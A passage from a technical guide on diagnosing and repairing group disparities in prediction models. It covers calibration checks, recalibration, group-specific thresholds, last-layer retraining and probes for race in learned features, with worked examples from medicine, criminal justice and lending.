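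The terms can be positive or negative, so differences in opposite directions cancel. The total could be near zero even if the score works badly for one group's positives and the other group's negatives. Analysts should therefore report each term as well as the sum.

### The case against equalising error rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue against equalising error rates when groups differ in risk. If treating diabetes early is worth 50 times the cost of a test, it makes sense to test anyone with a risk of at least 2%, whatever their race. This assumes the costs and benefits are the same for everyone.

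Whether a policy holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people near the cut-off (the margin). True and false positive rates also count people far from the cut-off, so these rates vary with the shape of each group's risk distribution. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

With accurate risk estimates and a cut-off of 1.5%, the false positive rate for diabetes screening is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans. A health service could test 75% of each group by using cut-offs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. But it would skip some Asian Americans at relatively high risk and test some white Americans who have little to gain. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every combination of risk distributions, the most beneficial policy gives groups unequal false positive rates.

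A higher FPR for a group also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has worse information about that group. When Corbett-Davies and Goel predicted arrests for violent crime in Broward County, the FPR was much higher for Black defendants, although their AUROC was also slightly higher (0.76 against 0.75). They then degraded the scores of Black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people. The FPRs became equal only when the AUROC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, little better than chance. Improving the model is more promising than degrading its scores. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers have less infra-marginality.

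### When the base rates or labels are themselves unfair

The argument takes the recorded outcomes as given, and critics can object to them on two grounds.

One objection is that the base rates reflect past injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending are a product of social and economic discrimination, but reply that this doesn't make the risk estimates inaccurate and that it would be misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying a real pattern. Their reply is a fair defence of the estimate but a weaker one of the decision, since a court or a bank still has to choose whether to act on a disadvantage that earlier discrimination created.

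The other objection is that the labels may be wrong, which undermines the calibration test itself. Suppose that half of each group is truly positive, but the records include every positive in group A and only 64% of those in group B. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 32%, as in the two-score example. A score calibrated to these records understates the risk in group B and still passes every calibration test that uses them. Chouldechova warns that this could affect the COMPAS data, because police identify the offender in only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label errors perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They recommend predicting outcomes less prone to error, such as arrests for violent crime instead of drug arrests.

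If one group regularly receives an effective treatment, fewer of its members fall ill than their untreated risk would suggest. Neher and Wolfson point out that, judged against medical records, a sound score then appears to overestimate that group's risk.

### Why ordinary training tends towards calibration

Developers rarely train a model to be calibrated within groups, but many models come close. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, explain why. They compare a model with the best possible score that uses all the features and group membership. If the model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best score by e, its average calibration error across groups is at most 4√e. An excess of 0.0001, for example, limits the calibration error to 4 percentage points. For a single group with a share q of the population, the limit is 2√(e/q),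 which grows as the group gets smaller. For the same excess, the limit is 6.3 points for a group with a 10% share.

The excess error is small when the model is flexible enough, it has enough training data, and the features reveal group membership well enough. The diabetes model without race doesn't meet the last condition, because age and body mass index don't show who is Asian American. COMPAS scores, which are computed without gender, have the same problem, so women with a score of seven reoffend about as often as men with a score of five.

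Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The scores were well calibrated by gender and race, and leaving out these two variables made calibration only slightly worse. More training data reduced the calibration error further, but not the difference in average scores between groups for people with the same outcome. Collecting more data of the same kind is therefore a reasonable way to reduce miscalibration, but it won't close a gap that comes from different base rates.

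### Testing calibration in each group

An analyst can test calibration with three checks, each on one group at a time.

1. Compare the group's average score with its base rate. In the first section's table, group B has an average score of 0.3 and a base rate of 0.5.
2. Draw a reliability curve. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes the usual method, which is to sort the cases by score, divide them into tenths, and plot the share of positives in each tenth against its average score. A calibrated score follows the diagonal.
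3. Fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the score, log(s / (1 − s)). Its slope should be 1. The analyst then fixes the slope at 1 and fits the intercept alone, which should be 0.

A positive intercept means the scores are too low overall. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, which *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* describes as low risks being predicted too low and high risks too high. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a score of 0.9 corresponds to an actual risk of 75%, and a score of 0.1 to 25%.

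A calibration slope of 1 does not show that a model is calibrated, because the slope is still exactly 1 when every score is too low by the same amount on the log-odds scale. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) found that 30 of 40 papers nevertheless interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration. The reliability curve shows directly when scores are too low, and *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) lists it among the essential items to report for any medical model.

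Calibration curves for small groups are noisy, so a visible difference between two curves needs a formal test. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) tested models of survival after heart transplantation by adding a group term to the regressions for the calibration intercept and slope. One model had a slope of 0.40 for Black recipients and 0.83 for white recipients (p = 0.017 for differences across racial and ethnic groups). Even a difference this large may be due to chance, because only three of the 112 tests had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce five or six.

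Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) describes synthetic patient data in which a score had no detectable error overall. The score underestimated risk in about a third of the patient-years, where Black patients were over-represented, and overestimated it elsewhere. Some of that group difference arose because Black patients were concentrated where the score was too low for everyone. But within that third, a gap remained between Black patients and others. Correcting the score for everyone in that third addresses the shared error, but closing the remaining gap requires a correction that differs by group.

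### Recalibrating and reading the result

The simplest correction changes only the intercept, as *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* did for a model in two Kenyan hospitals. Platt scaling also changes the slope. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical models, applies it separately to each group:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

The analyst estimates α and β for each group on cases outside the final test set. If α is positive, recalibration leaves each group's ROC curve unchanged. But it can change the order of people from different groups, which is how it removes an offset.

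The method requires knowing each person's group when the model is in use. American constitutional law treats government decisions based explicitly on race as suspect. However, some uses of group membership are established. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for men and women.

Applying the same threshold before and after recalibration shows how much of a gap comes from miscalibration. In the previous section's worked example, the scores were normally distributed and the TPR gap was 34 points at a threshold of 1. If both groups have a base rate of 50%, a score of 1 means a 50% risk in group A but a 75% risk in group B. In group B, a 50% risk corresponds to an original score of 0.25, so using a 50% risk threshold after recalibration raises its TPR from 0.500 to 0.773 and shrinks the gap to 7 points. The remaining 7 points reflect the weaker separation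 in group B.

If group B's base rate is 20% instead, a 50% risk corresponds to an original score of 1.17. Recalibration then lowers group B's TPR to 0.431 and widens the gap to 41 points. The original scores were too high for group B at this threshold, which had masked part of the difference.

| Calibration before | Base rates | TPR gap after recalibration | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs between groups | Equal or different | Mostly gone | Miscalibration caused the gap, and corrected scores repair it |
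| Differs between groups | Equal or different | Larger | Miscalibration was masking a difference in risk or separation |
| Good in both groups | Different | About the same | The groups' risks differ, and equal error rates would need different risk thresholds |
| Good in both groups | Equal | About the same | The score separates one group less well, so the features, labels and patients need checking |

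A similar comparison can split a gap in overall performance into differences in calibration and in sharpness, meaning how well the score distinguishes between cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recalibrates a model on each group and attributes the remaining gap to sharpness. In a public sample of intensive-care records, the model was sharper for African American patients, but its worse calibration for them outweighed this advantage.

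### Calibrating groups to the same base rate

Standard recalibration fits each group's scores to that group's own base rate. This is undesirable if the base rates differ only because of how the data were collected. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied models that detect a collapsed lung on chest radiographs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, and three quarters of the training images with a collapsed lung also showed a drain. A model can therefore use the drain as a shortcut, and it then misses untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

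Kina and Petersen see this as a consequence of the tendency that Liu and colleagues described: the model calibrates images with and without drains to their different base rates. Their remedy recalibrates both groups as if they had the same base rate. For a score that is already calibrated within groups, this multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the common base rate / odds of the group's base rate)

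They measured one AUROC on diseased lungs without drains and healthy lungs with drains, and another on diseased lungs with drains and healthy lungs without them. These are the two xAUCs from the previous section, so a difference between them suggests an offset. Recalibration raised the first from 0.23 to 0.73 but lowered the second from 0.995 to 0.73. This removed the offset, but also the very high accuracy on images where the shortcut had worked. With frozen features from MedImageInsight, a large pretrained model for medical images, the correction went too far and reversed the gap, raising the first AUROC from 0.64 to 0.90 and lowering the second from 0.90 to 0.73.

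The evidence covers only one shortcut and test sets of 100 images, and the groups were not demographic. The method also requires knowing at the time of use whether an image shows a drain.

For demographic groups, it is hard to tell whether a difference in base rates is real among the people the model will serve or an artefact of how a hospital's patients entered the dataset. In the two-score example, calibrating group B to a base rate of 50% would change its score of 0.2 to 0.35. If the group's 32% base rate is an artefact, 0.35 is the better estimate. If it is real, only 20% of the people who scored 0.2 are positive, and the correction introduces an error.

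## Changing the threshold as a test and as a repair

Splitting a gap along the ROC curves gives each group a hypothetical threshold, based on cases the analyst has already seen. In a stricter test, the analyst chooses the separate thresholds on one set of cases and measures the gap on another. The result also shows the gap a hospital or lender could expect if it adopted separate thresholds as a repair.

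### Running the test

1. Divide the cases into a training set, a validation set and a test set, and train the model on the first.
2. On the validation set, choose the shared threshold. Then choose a threshold for each group that meets a target fixed beforehand, such as a TPR of 85%.
3. Freeze all the thresholds.
4. On the test set, record each group's TPR and FPR under the shared threshold and again under the separate ones.

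Thresholds chosen on the test set would close the gap there by construction. Thresholds chosen on the training set can fail on new cases, because some models fit their training cases so closely that they score new cases quite differently. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, gives an example from a US health survey of 15,830 people, where a random forest fitted 99.6% of its training labels. Thresholds chosen on those training cases to equalise the share of each racial group that the model called positive widened the difference on new cases from 9 percentage points to 25. Thresholds chosen on held-out cases narrowed it to 4 points.

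### What separate thresholds can reach

Hardt and colleagues worked out which combinations of error rates a classifier can achieve when each group has its own threshold. The two targets they define are "equal opportunity", which requires the same TPR in every group, and "equalised odds", which also requires the same FPR.

If the scores are continuous, then for any given TPR, some threshold in each group will produce it, so one fixed threshold per group is enough to achieve equal opportunity.

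Equalised odds requires all groups to share an operating point. If the ROC curves match, separate thresholds achieve this. If they don't, the curves may meet only at the corners, where the model flags nobody or everybody, or at a crossing with a poor balance of errors. Hardt and colleagues solve this by giving a group two thresholds. They call every case above the higher one positive and every case below the lower one negative, and flip a weighted coin for the cases in between. This reaches operating points below the group's ROC curve, and points above it only where the curve dips below a straight line joining two of its points. The groups can share only a point that all of them can reach, so the highest TPR they can share at each FPR is that of the worst group.

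In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, group B's curve runs below group A's everywhere. With a threshold of 0.5, group B has an FPR of 15.9% and a TPR of 69.1%. To bring group A to the same point, a hospital could set group A's threshold at 0.84 and then cancel 21% of its alarms at random. Compared with the original threshold of 1, group A's FPR stays the same and its TPR falls from 84.1% to 69.1%. This 15-point drop equals the ranking part of the gap at that FPR, and it closes the gap without improving group B's results.

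Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because poor predictions in the worst-served group now hurt the decision maker, who therefore has a reason to improve them. The argument suits a lender, whose profits fall when those predictions are poor, but it is weaker for a hospital, where the patients whose disease goes undetected bear much of the harm.

### Why a closed gap does not identify the cause

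Setting a separate threshold for each group can almost always equalise the TPRs, whatever caused the gap. The table shows the results of this repair for two of the earlier examples. Gaps are group A's rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

| Example | Group B's threshold | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset only | Shared (0.7) | 14 | 6 |
| Offset only | Lowered to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Offset and weaker separation | Shared (1.0) | 34 | 9 |
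| Offset and weaker separation | Lowered to 0 | 0 | −15 |

Changing the threshold closes the TPR gap in both examples. In the first, it also closes the FPR gap, as expected if the scores are only offset. In the second, the FPR gap reverses because the new threshold trades missed cases for false alarms, which masks the weaker separation. The two examples would look the same in an evaluation that reported only TPRs.

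The test requires each group's false positive and false negative rates, before and after the threshold change. If the gaps between groups close for both rates, an offset in the scores explains the disparity at that operating point. If one gap closes while the other opens to the same group's disadvantage, the model ranks that group's cases less accurately.

A study of Canadian college students shows that the rates themselves matter, as well as the gaps between them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined early-warning systems, which predict who will complete a programme so that advisors can contact the others. Colleges often buy these systems and cannot change the model inside. The researchers built a replica and tested six ways of adjusting its outputs on 42,138 student records. A positive here is a student the model predicts will succeed, so a false positive is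 a struggling student whom advisors don't contact.

One method, Modification with Bias Scores, changes individual predictions until the gap is small enough. It had this effect on the gender gap:

| | Women's TPR | Men's TPR | Women's FPR | Men's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 96.6% | 93.1% | 56.1% | 40.6% |
| After | 99.8% | 99.5% | 83.7% | 73.4% |

Both gaps shrank, but only because the method predicted success for nearly everyone. It now missed about three quarters of the struggling men and more than four fifths of the struggling women. Gaps have to close when all rates approach 100%, so this result doesn't show whether the threshold or the learned features caused the disparities.

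Published results from two other methods allow a better check, because for women and men both methods amount to threshold changes on the same scores. At a threshold of 0.6, women had a TPR of 94.1% and an FPR of 49.6%. At a threshold between 0.39 and 0.46, men had a TPR of 94.9% and an FPR of 45.0%. Men did better on both measures, so their ROC curve runs above women's in this region. Women had the higher TPR before any adjustment, so the offset had concealed a small weakness in how the model ranked them.

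Even when both gaps close at sensible error rates, the result holds only for the operating point tested. Groups A and C from the earlier example of crossing curves have the same TPR (88%) and FPR (20%) at a shared threshold of 0.84, although the model ranks them differently on either side of it. Repeating the test at two or three target TPRs can reveal such differences. The test also doesn't show why the scores are offset, which the calibration checks in the previous section address.

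### A repair that worked: screening for heart attacks

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent example of a gap that closes on both measures, in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used the 2022 edition of a US telephone survey, in which 25,108 of 442,067 respondents reported having had a heart attack. Their main model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate, visible contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. They trained it five times on different splits of the data. Each time, they set a shared threshold on validation data to detect at least 85% of cases, then chose separate thresholds for women and men that equalised the TPR.

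| Test-set result, average of five runs | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| TPR gap between women and men | 12.8 points | 1.3 points |
| FPR gap | 14.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 3.8 points | 7.0 points |
| Overall TPR | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Overall share of negatives called negative | 67.9% | 66.3% |

The shared threshold missed more heart attacks among women than among men. Lowering women's threshold relative to men's closed both this gap and the gap in false-positive rates, so women must also have had a lower false-positive rate at the shared threshold. An offset between the two groups' scores would produce this pattern, and the test-set figures suggest that differences in ranking contributed little at this operating point. A gradient-boosting model had almost the same gaps as the first model, both before and after the change, so the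 choice of model was not responsible either.

The gap in positive predictive value grew because the groups' base rates differ, as follows from Chouldechova's formula. With a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 34%, for example, 16% of flagged people are real cases in a group with a base rate of 7%, compared with 9% in a group with a base rate of 4%. Adopting the repair therefore means accepting that a flagged woman and a flagged man have different chances of being real cases.

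Two repairs besides separate thresholds also worked. Reweighting the training data reduced the TPR gap to 0.9 points. Editing the model's sex-related terms and then adjusting each group's baseline score reduced it to 1.0 points. Deleting the terms that involve sex left a gap of 4.3 points and produced more false alarms, since other features still carried much of the difference.

The same approach did less for other groups. The TPR gap between racial and ethnic groups fell from 24.3 to 8.2 points with little change in false alarms. The 59.7-point gap between age bands closed only with a large increase in false alarms. An analyst who looked only at sex would have wrongly concluded that thresholds could also solve the model's age disparity.

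### Comparing repairs on equal terms

Developers can also try to close a gap by changing the training data or the training algorithm. Researchers report in hundreds of papers that these methods work better than setting a separate threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trace many of these results to two flawed comparisons. Researchers often built the competing methods on different underlying models, so a method could look better only because its model was better. They also compared thresholds that made error rates exactly equal with methods that only narrowed the gap, and narrowing a gap usually reduces accuracy less than closing it.

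Suppose model M is accurate but has a large gap between groups, while model N, trained with a fairness method, is less accurate but has a small gap. To compare them, Cruz and Hardt use "unprocessing", which means choosing new group thresholds for N that maximise accuracy and ignore fairness. This shows how accurate a classifier N's scores can produce without a fairness constraint on the thresholds. If M is still more accurate, its scores are probably better, and giving M separate group thresholds that allow the same gap as the original N should produce a classifier at least as accurate as the original N.

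They tested this on five prediction tasks from a US census survey, such as income and employment, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of model type and fairness method with 50 random settings each. They unprocessed all the models on validation data, picked the most accurate one, and computed its best group thresholds for each permitted gap in error rates. They also ran further experiments with two racial groups instead of four, and one on a separate survey of healthcare use, for a total of 11,000 models in 11 scenarios.

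On the test data, the most accurate model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model built with a fairness method. Such methods can therefore help, but here they did so by improving the scores, while adjusting the thresholds reduced the gap.

A theorem by Hardt and colleagues makes this result plausible. If a score is close to the best possible one, the best equalised-odds classifier derived from it is close to the best that any method could achieve. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting probably comes close to the best possible score on tabular data. They did not test images or text, where a network's scores for a small group may be far from the best possible. If so, learning better features could produce a better equalised-odds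 classifier than adjusting thresholds on the existing scores.

To diagnose a disparity, evaluators should adjust the old model's thresholds before crediting a new model with better features. If the old model, with a separate threshold for each group, matches the retrained model's TPR and FPR in both groups, the smaller gap is no evidence that retraining improved the features.

### When threshold repairs fail or do harm

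*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* paints a much worse picture of threshold repairs, also on census data. Its threshold optimiser, which aimed at equalised odds, reduced the largest error-rate gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points. Averaged over all runs, it had these costs:

| Loss compared with the unadjusted model | Whole population | Worst-off subgroup |
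|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13.3 points | 13.3 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 5.7 points | 3.2 points |

Much of the loss in plain accuracy reflects the change of operating point described earlier. The loss in balanced accuracy is harder to dismiss, because the optimiser was trying to maximise balanced accuracy. The population as a whole lost more than the worst-off subgroup, which fits Hardt's geometry, where groups with better curves have to come down to the level of the worst. The paper calls this "levelling down".

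The audit conflicts with Cruz and Hardt less than it seems to, because the two used different methods. Cruz and Hardt kept only the four largest racial groups, let the permitted gap vary and started from the most accurate of 1,000 models. The audit required equal error rates, used logistic regression for its main results and measured the losses across about a dozen subgroups, some of them small. Requiring exactly equal error rates causes large losses when one group's curve is poor or badly estimated. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, permitting a gap of 5 points removed the need for random decisions.

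Narla ran a similar optimiser on eight evaluations in areas including criminal justice, lending, health and education. The target was an equal share of positive decisions in each group, not an equal TPR. The repair reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where it had exceeded 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points.

Four of the five failures at high disparity came from tiny groups, such as the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in one test set. These four failures became improvements when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test cases. The fifth came from thresholds chosen on training data. The three increases at low disparity were all 2.2 points or less, so they are weak evidence of harm. A more serious increase occurred when Narla aimed for equalised odds in a model of agricultural loans, where the gap in error rates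 rose from 7 to 18 points.

A repair can also equalise the rates between groups while greatly changing the predictions for everyone. One consumer loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest quarter. The repair made these rates about equal by raising predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of this increase came from the optimiser's switch to balanced accuracy, but Narla did not separate that part from the rest.

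McConvey and colleagues corrected the model's scores separately for each gender, but this changed none of the 42,138 predictions. This suggests that the gender gap did not come from miscalibration near the threshold. Another method set a separate threshold for each gender so that the model predicted success for about half of each group. Women's TPR fell from 97% to 59% and men's from 93% to 64%, which turned a 3.5-point gap in women's favour into a 4.2-point gap in men's favour. About half of all students would have needed a call from an advisor, far more than the college could manage.

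Two further methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, so in the comparison by residency they favoured international students. The model already predicted success for 92% of international students, against 76% of domestic students, and both methods widened this gap. An analyst should check which group a repair favours before checking whether the gap has closed.

### The objection to using group membership

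With separate thresholds, two people with the same score can receive different decisions because of their race or sex. Many people consider this unfair in itself, and American employment law restricts decisions based explicitly on these characteristics.

Some methods try to avoid treating groups differently by using group membership in training but not in decisions. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley argue that these methods still treat groups differently, through features that reveal membership. In their invented hiring example, a model that selects on work experience hires more men. A method of this kind brings the hiring rates close together by also rewarding long hair. It rejects some short-haired women whom the first model would have hired, accepts some long-haired men, and lowers accuracy from 96% to 74%. They prove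 that using a separate threshold for each group is at least as accurate for the same hiring rates, and the people most likely to be suitable within each group are still selected first. They don't settle whether explicit group thresholds are legal.

The strength of the objection depends on what the scores mean. It is weaker if the same score stands for a higher risk in one group, because separate thresholds can then hold people with equal risks to the same standard. It applies in full if the scores are calibrated within groups, since separate thresholds then hold people with equal risks to different standards. The objection applies only to the repair, because nobody's treatment depends on the result of the test, which requires group labels only for the validation and test cases.

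## Testing whether the learned features are at fault

If a ranking disparity remains after the analyst sets separate thresholds, it can come from the features, the prediction layer, the labels or the mix of patients. The analyst can narrow these possibilities by changing one model component at a time.

### Four interventions

1. Keep the whole model and move each group's threshold.
2. Keep the features and retrain the prediction layer on data with equal numbers of positives and negatives from each group.
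3. Keep the features and fit a separate prediction layer for each group.
4. Replace the features, for example with those of a network trained on more images, and fit the prediction layer as in step 2.

Suppose a network produces two features for each case. Negatives average 0 on both features in both groups. Positives in group A average 2 on the first feature and 0 on the second, while positives in group B average 0 on the first and 2 on the second. Within each class of each group, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The features can separate positives from negatives equally well in both groups, but group A supplied most of the training data, and the prediction layer weights the first feature three times as heavily as the second.

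| Prediction layer | Weights on the two features | AUROC in group A | AUROC in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 and 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 1 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Separate layers | 1 and 0 in group A, 0 and 1 in group B | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Moving the thresholds leaves the original AUROCs unchanged. Retraining the layer closes the gap, but group A loses 7 points because both groups have to share one set of weights. Training a separate layer for each group shows that the features contained enough information for both. If group B's positives averaged only 1 on the second feature, even the best weights for group B would reach an AUROC of just 0.76, and the group would need different features.

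| The gap closes when the analyst | This supports | This leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the thresholds, and both TPR and FPR match | The scores are offset at that operating point | Why they are offset |
| Retrains the layer on balanced data | The old weights contributed to the gap | Whether the ranking improved, and whether the better-served group lost |
| Fits a layer for each group | The groups need different weights on the same features | Whether better features would let one layer serve both |
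| Replaces the features | The old features lacked something that the input contained | Whether the new design, the new training data or chance made the difference |

Retraining the layer can close a gap without improving the ranking. If one feature marks group membership and the layer gives it a negative weight, the weight acts as an offset that lowers every score in that group by a similar amount. Retraining on balanced data will probably shrink or remove that weight. The analyst should therefore draw the ROC curves and split the gap again after each intervention.

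### Retraining the prediction layer

Very large networks can have a low average error and still fail on subgroups that seldom appear in the training data. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) asked whether this failure arises in a network's features or in its prediction layer.

The tests used two image collections, CelebA and Waterbirds. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, and blond men make up less than 1% of its training images. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the rarest combination of bird and background makes up about 1% of its training images. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) had found that, after ordinary training, the error rate in the worst-served subgroup was 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA. Larger networks lowered the average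 error but not the error in these subgroups.

Menon and colleagues kept the learned features fixed and tried two corrections. One retrained the prediction layer, for instance after discarding some cases from the dominant subgroups. The other kept the layer and used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each background or hair colour. Both were competitive with methods that change the training of the whole network, and once corrected, larger networks could have a lower error in the worst-served subgroup. The threshold correction worked because the subgroups' scores were consistently shifted relative to each other. Much of the error on these data therefore came from the threshold and could be corrected without changing the features or the ranking. Menon and colleagues limit their claim to "certain settings".

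Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested the features more directly. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then replaced the background of the test images with plain grey.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
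|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised the birds about equally well when the background was not misleading. The features had captured the birds, but the prediction layer also relied on the background. The proposed remedy, deep feature reweighting, retrains that layer on a small set of new images in which bird and background are unrelated. It matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks. According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023), the method rests on the hypothesis that networks learn the relevant features for all groups but give too much weight to misleading ones.

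The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so some of their bird features may come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed one of two classes that were harder to tell apart: two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The label depended on the bottom half, but the top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

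With a perfect match, the networks used only the top half and got every case in the worst group wrong. A new prediction layer still recovered high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When the training data included a few exceptions (a 99% or 95% match), the new layer came close to the best achievable accuracy for all three pairs. Features can therefore be at fault when an easy cue predicts the label perfectly and the real signal is much harder to learn.

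These results only partly transfer to demographic groups. Worst-group accuracy in Waterbirds is the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background. Like a TPR, it depends on the threshold, so it can rise without the ranking improving. Also, a bird looks the same on any background, but a disease may look different in older patients.

### When a retrained layer fails

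Even if the features are good, retraining the last layer may not close the gap if the analyst has too few suitable cases. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that the method needs a small group-balanced dataset free of the misleading cue. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the network's training cases, as Menon's group had done, worked significantly worse than using held-out cases. This is probably because the network fits its training cases closely, which also makes thresholds chosen on them unreliable.

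Balance matters because a larger group contributes more extreme cases, which can pull the boundary between the classes out of place. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* gives this as the reason discarding cases from the larger group can help. But it also leaves fewer cases to learn from.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out this cost for two classes of unequal size. Their theory assumes independent, normally distributed features and a layer that minimises squared error. Let d be the number of features, n the number of retraining cases and π the share of the rarer class. Giving the rarer class more weight can equalise the two classes' error rates only if

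d / n < 2π

With 1,024 features, as in Glocker and colleagues' main network, and a rarer class of 10%, the analyst needs more than 5,120 cases. Below that number, the rarer class keeps the higher error rate however much weight it gets. Above it, the right weight is larger than the usual choice, which is the ratio of the class sizes:

weight = r + (r − 1) × (d/n) / (2π − d/n), where r = (1 − π) / π

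If the rarer class makes up 20% of cases and there are five cases per feature, the usual weight is 4 but the formula gives 7. If the class averages are also four standard deviations apart, an ideal layer would have an error rate of 2.3%. The theory gives an error rate of 5.5% in both classes with a weight of 7, and 9.1% after discarding cases from the larger class until the sizes match. An analyst who discarded cases this way might blame the features for errors caused by having too few cases.

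Features in real networks overlap, so the effective number is smaller than 1,024 and the required sample is smaller too. In experiments on CelebA, Stromberg and colleagues still found that the best weight rose as the number of cases fell. A simple check is to retrain the layer on a quarter, a half and all of the available cases. If the smaller group's AUROC is still rising when all the cases are used, the test can't yet show that the features are at fault.

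A separate layer for each group is also limited by the shortage of data, because each layer is fitted to only part of it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, found in preliminary tests that fitting a separate classifier for each group raised error rates for both groups. The analyst can separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the weights by comparing each group's own layer with a shared layer fitted to the same number of cases.

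Earlier layers may also hold useful information that is missing from the final features. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) therefore fits the new layer to features from all depths. The method selected mostly features from deeper layers. If this closes a gap that ordinary retraining left open, the final features are at fault, but the network doesn't need to learn from new images.

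### Why a probe is not enough

Many researchers instead test whether a simple classifier, called a probe, can recover a patient's race or sex from the learned features. Glocker and colleagues call their version the supervised prediction layer information test (SPLIT). The analyst freezes a network trained to detect disease, removes its prediction layer and trains a new one to predict race or sex from the same features. An earlier study had predicted race well this way and concluded that disease models were likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

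Glocker and colleagues show why this doesn't follow, using the example of a model that sorts objects by colour while a probe looks for their shape. They distinguish three scenarios:

- **Scenario A:** colour and shape depend on different features. The features learned for colour are useless for shape, and the probe fails.
- **Scenario B:** colour and shape depend on the same features with different weights. The probe succeeds, although shape plays no part in the prediction of colour.
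- **Scenario C:** colour and shape share both the features and the way the model combines them. The probe succeeds, and the prediction of colour may use shape.

Scenario B is easy to construct. If disease depends on the sum of two independent features with equal variance and sex depends on their difference, the two features together predict both perfectly. But if the features are also normally distributed, their sum contains no information about their difference.

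A successful probe is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a model uses group information. It is necessary because the model computes its score from a weighted sum of the features. If that sum is higher on average in one group, it already predicts the group better than chance, so an adequate probe should too.

Control experiments show that a probe's success can mean little. Glocker and colleagues trained probes to predict race from the features of four networks, and tested the probes on chest radiographs from CheXpert, a public collection from one American hospital.

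| Source of the features | AUROC, White | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| No training, random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on radiographs, so it can't have learned to use race for detecting disease. Its features still predicted race as accurately as the disease models' features did. Even random transformations of the image preserved some information about race. Without such controls, a probe result provides little evidence about what disease training added.

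Differences in base rates can also make a probe succeed. In the earlier example of a calibrated score with two values, half of group A but only a fifth of group B scored 0.8. A probe given only this score would predict group membership with an AUROC of 0.65, although the score contains only information about risk.

### Looking for actual use

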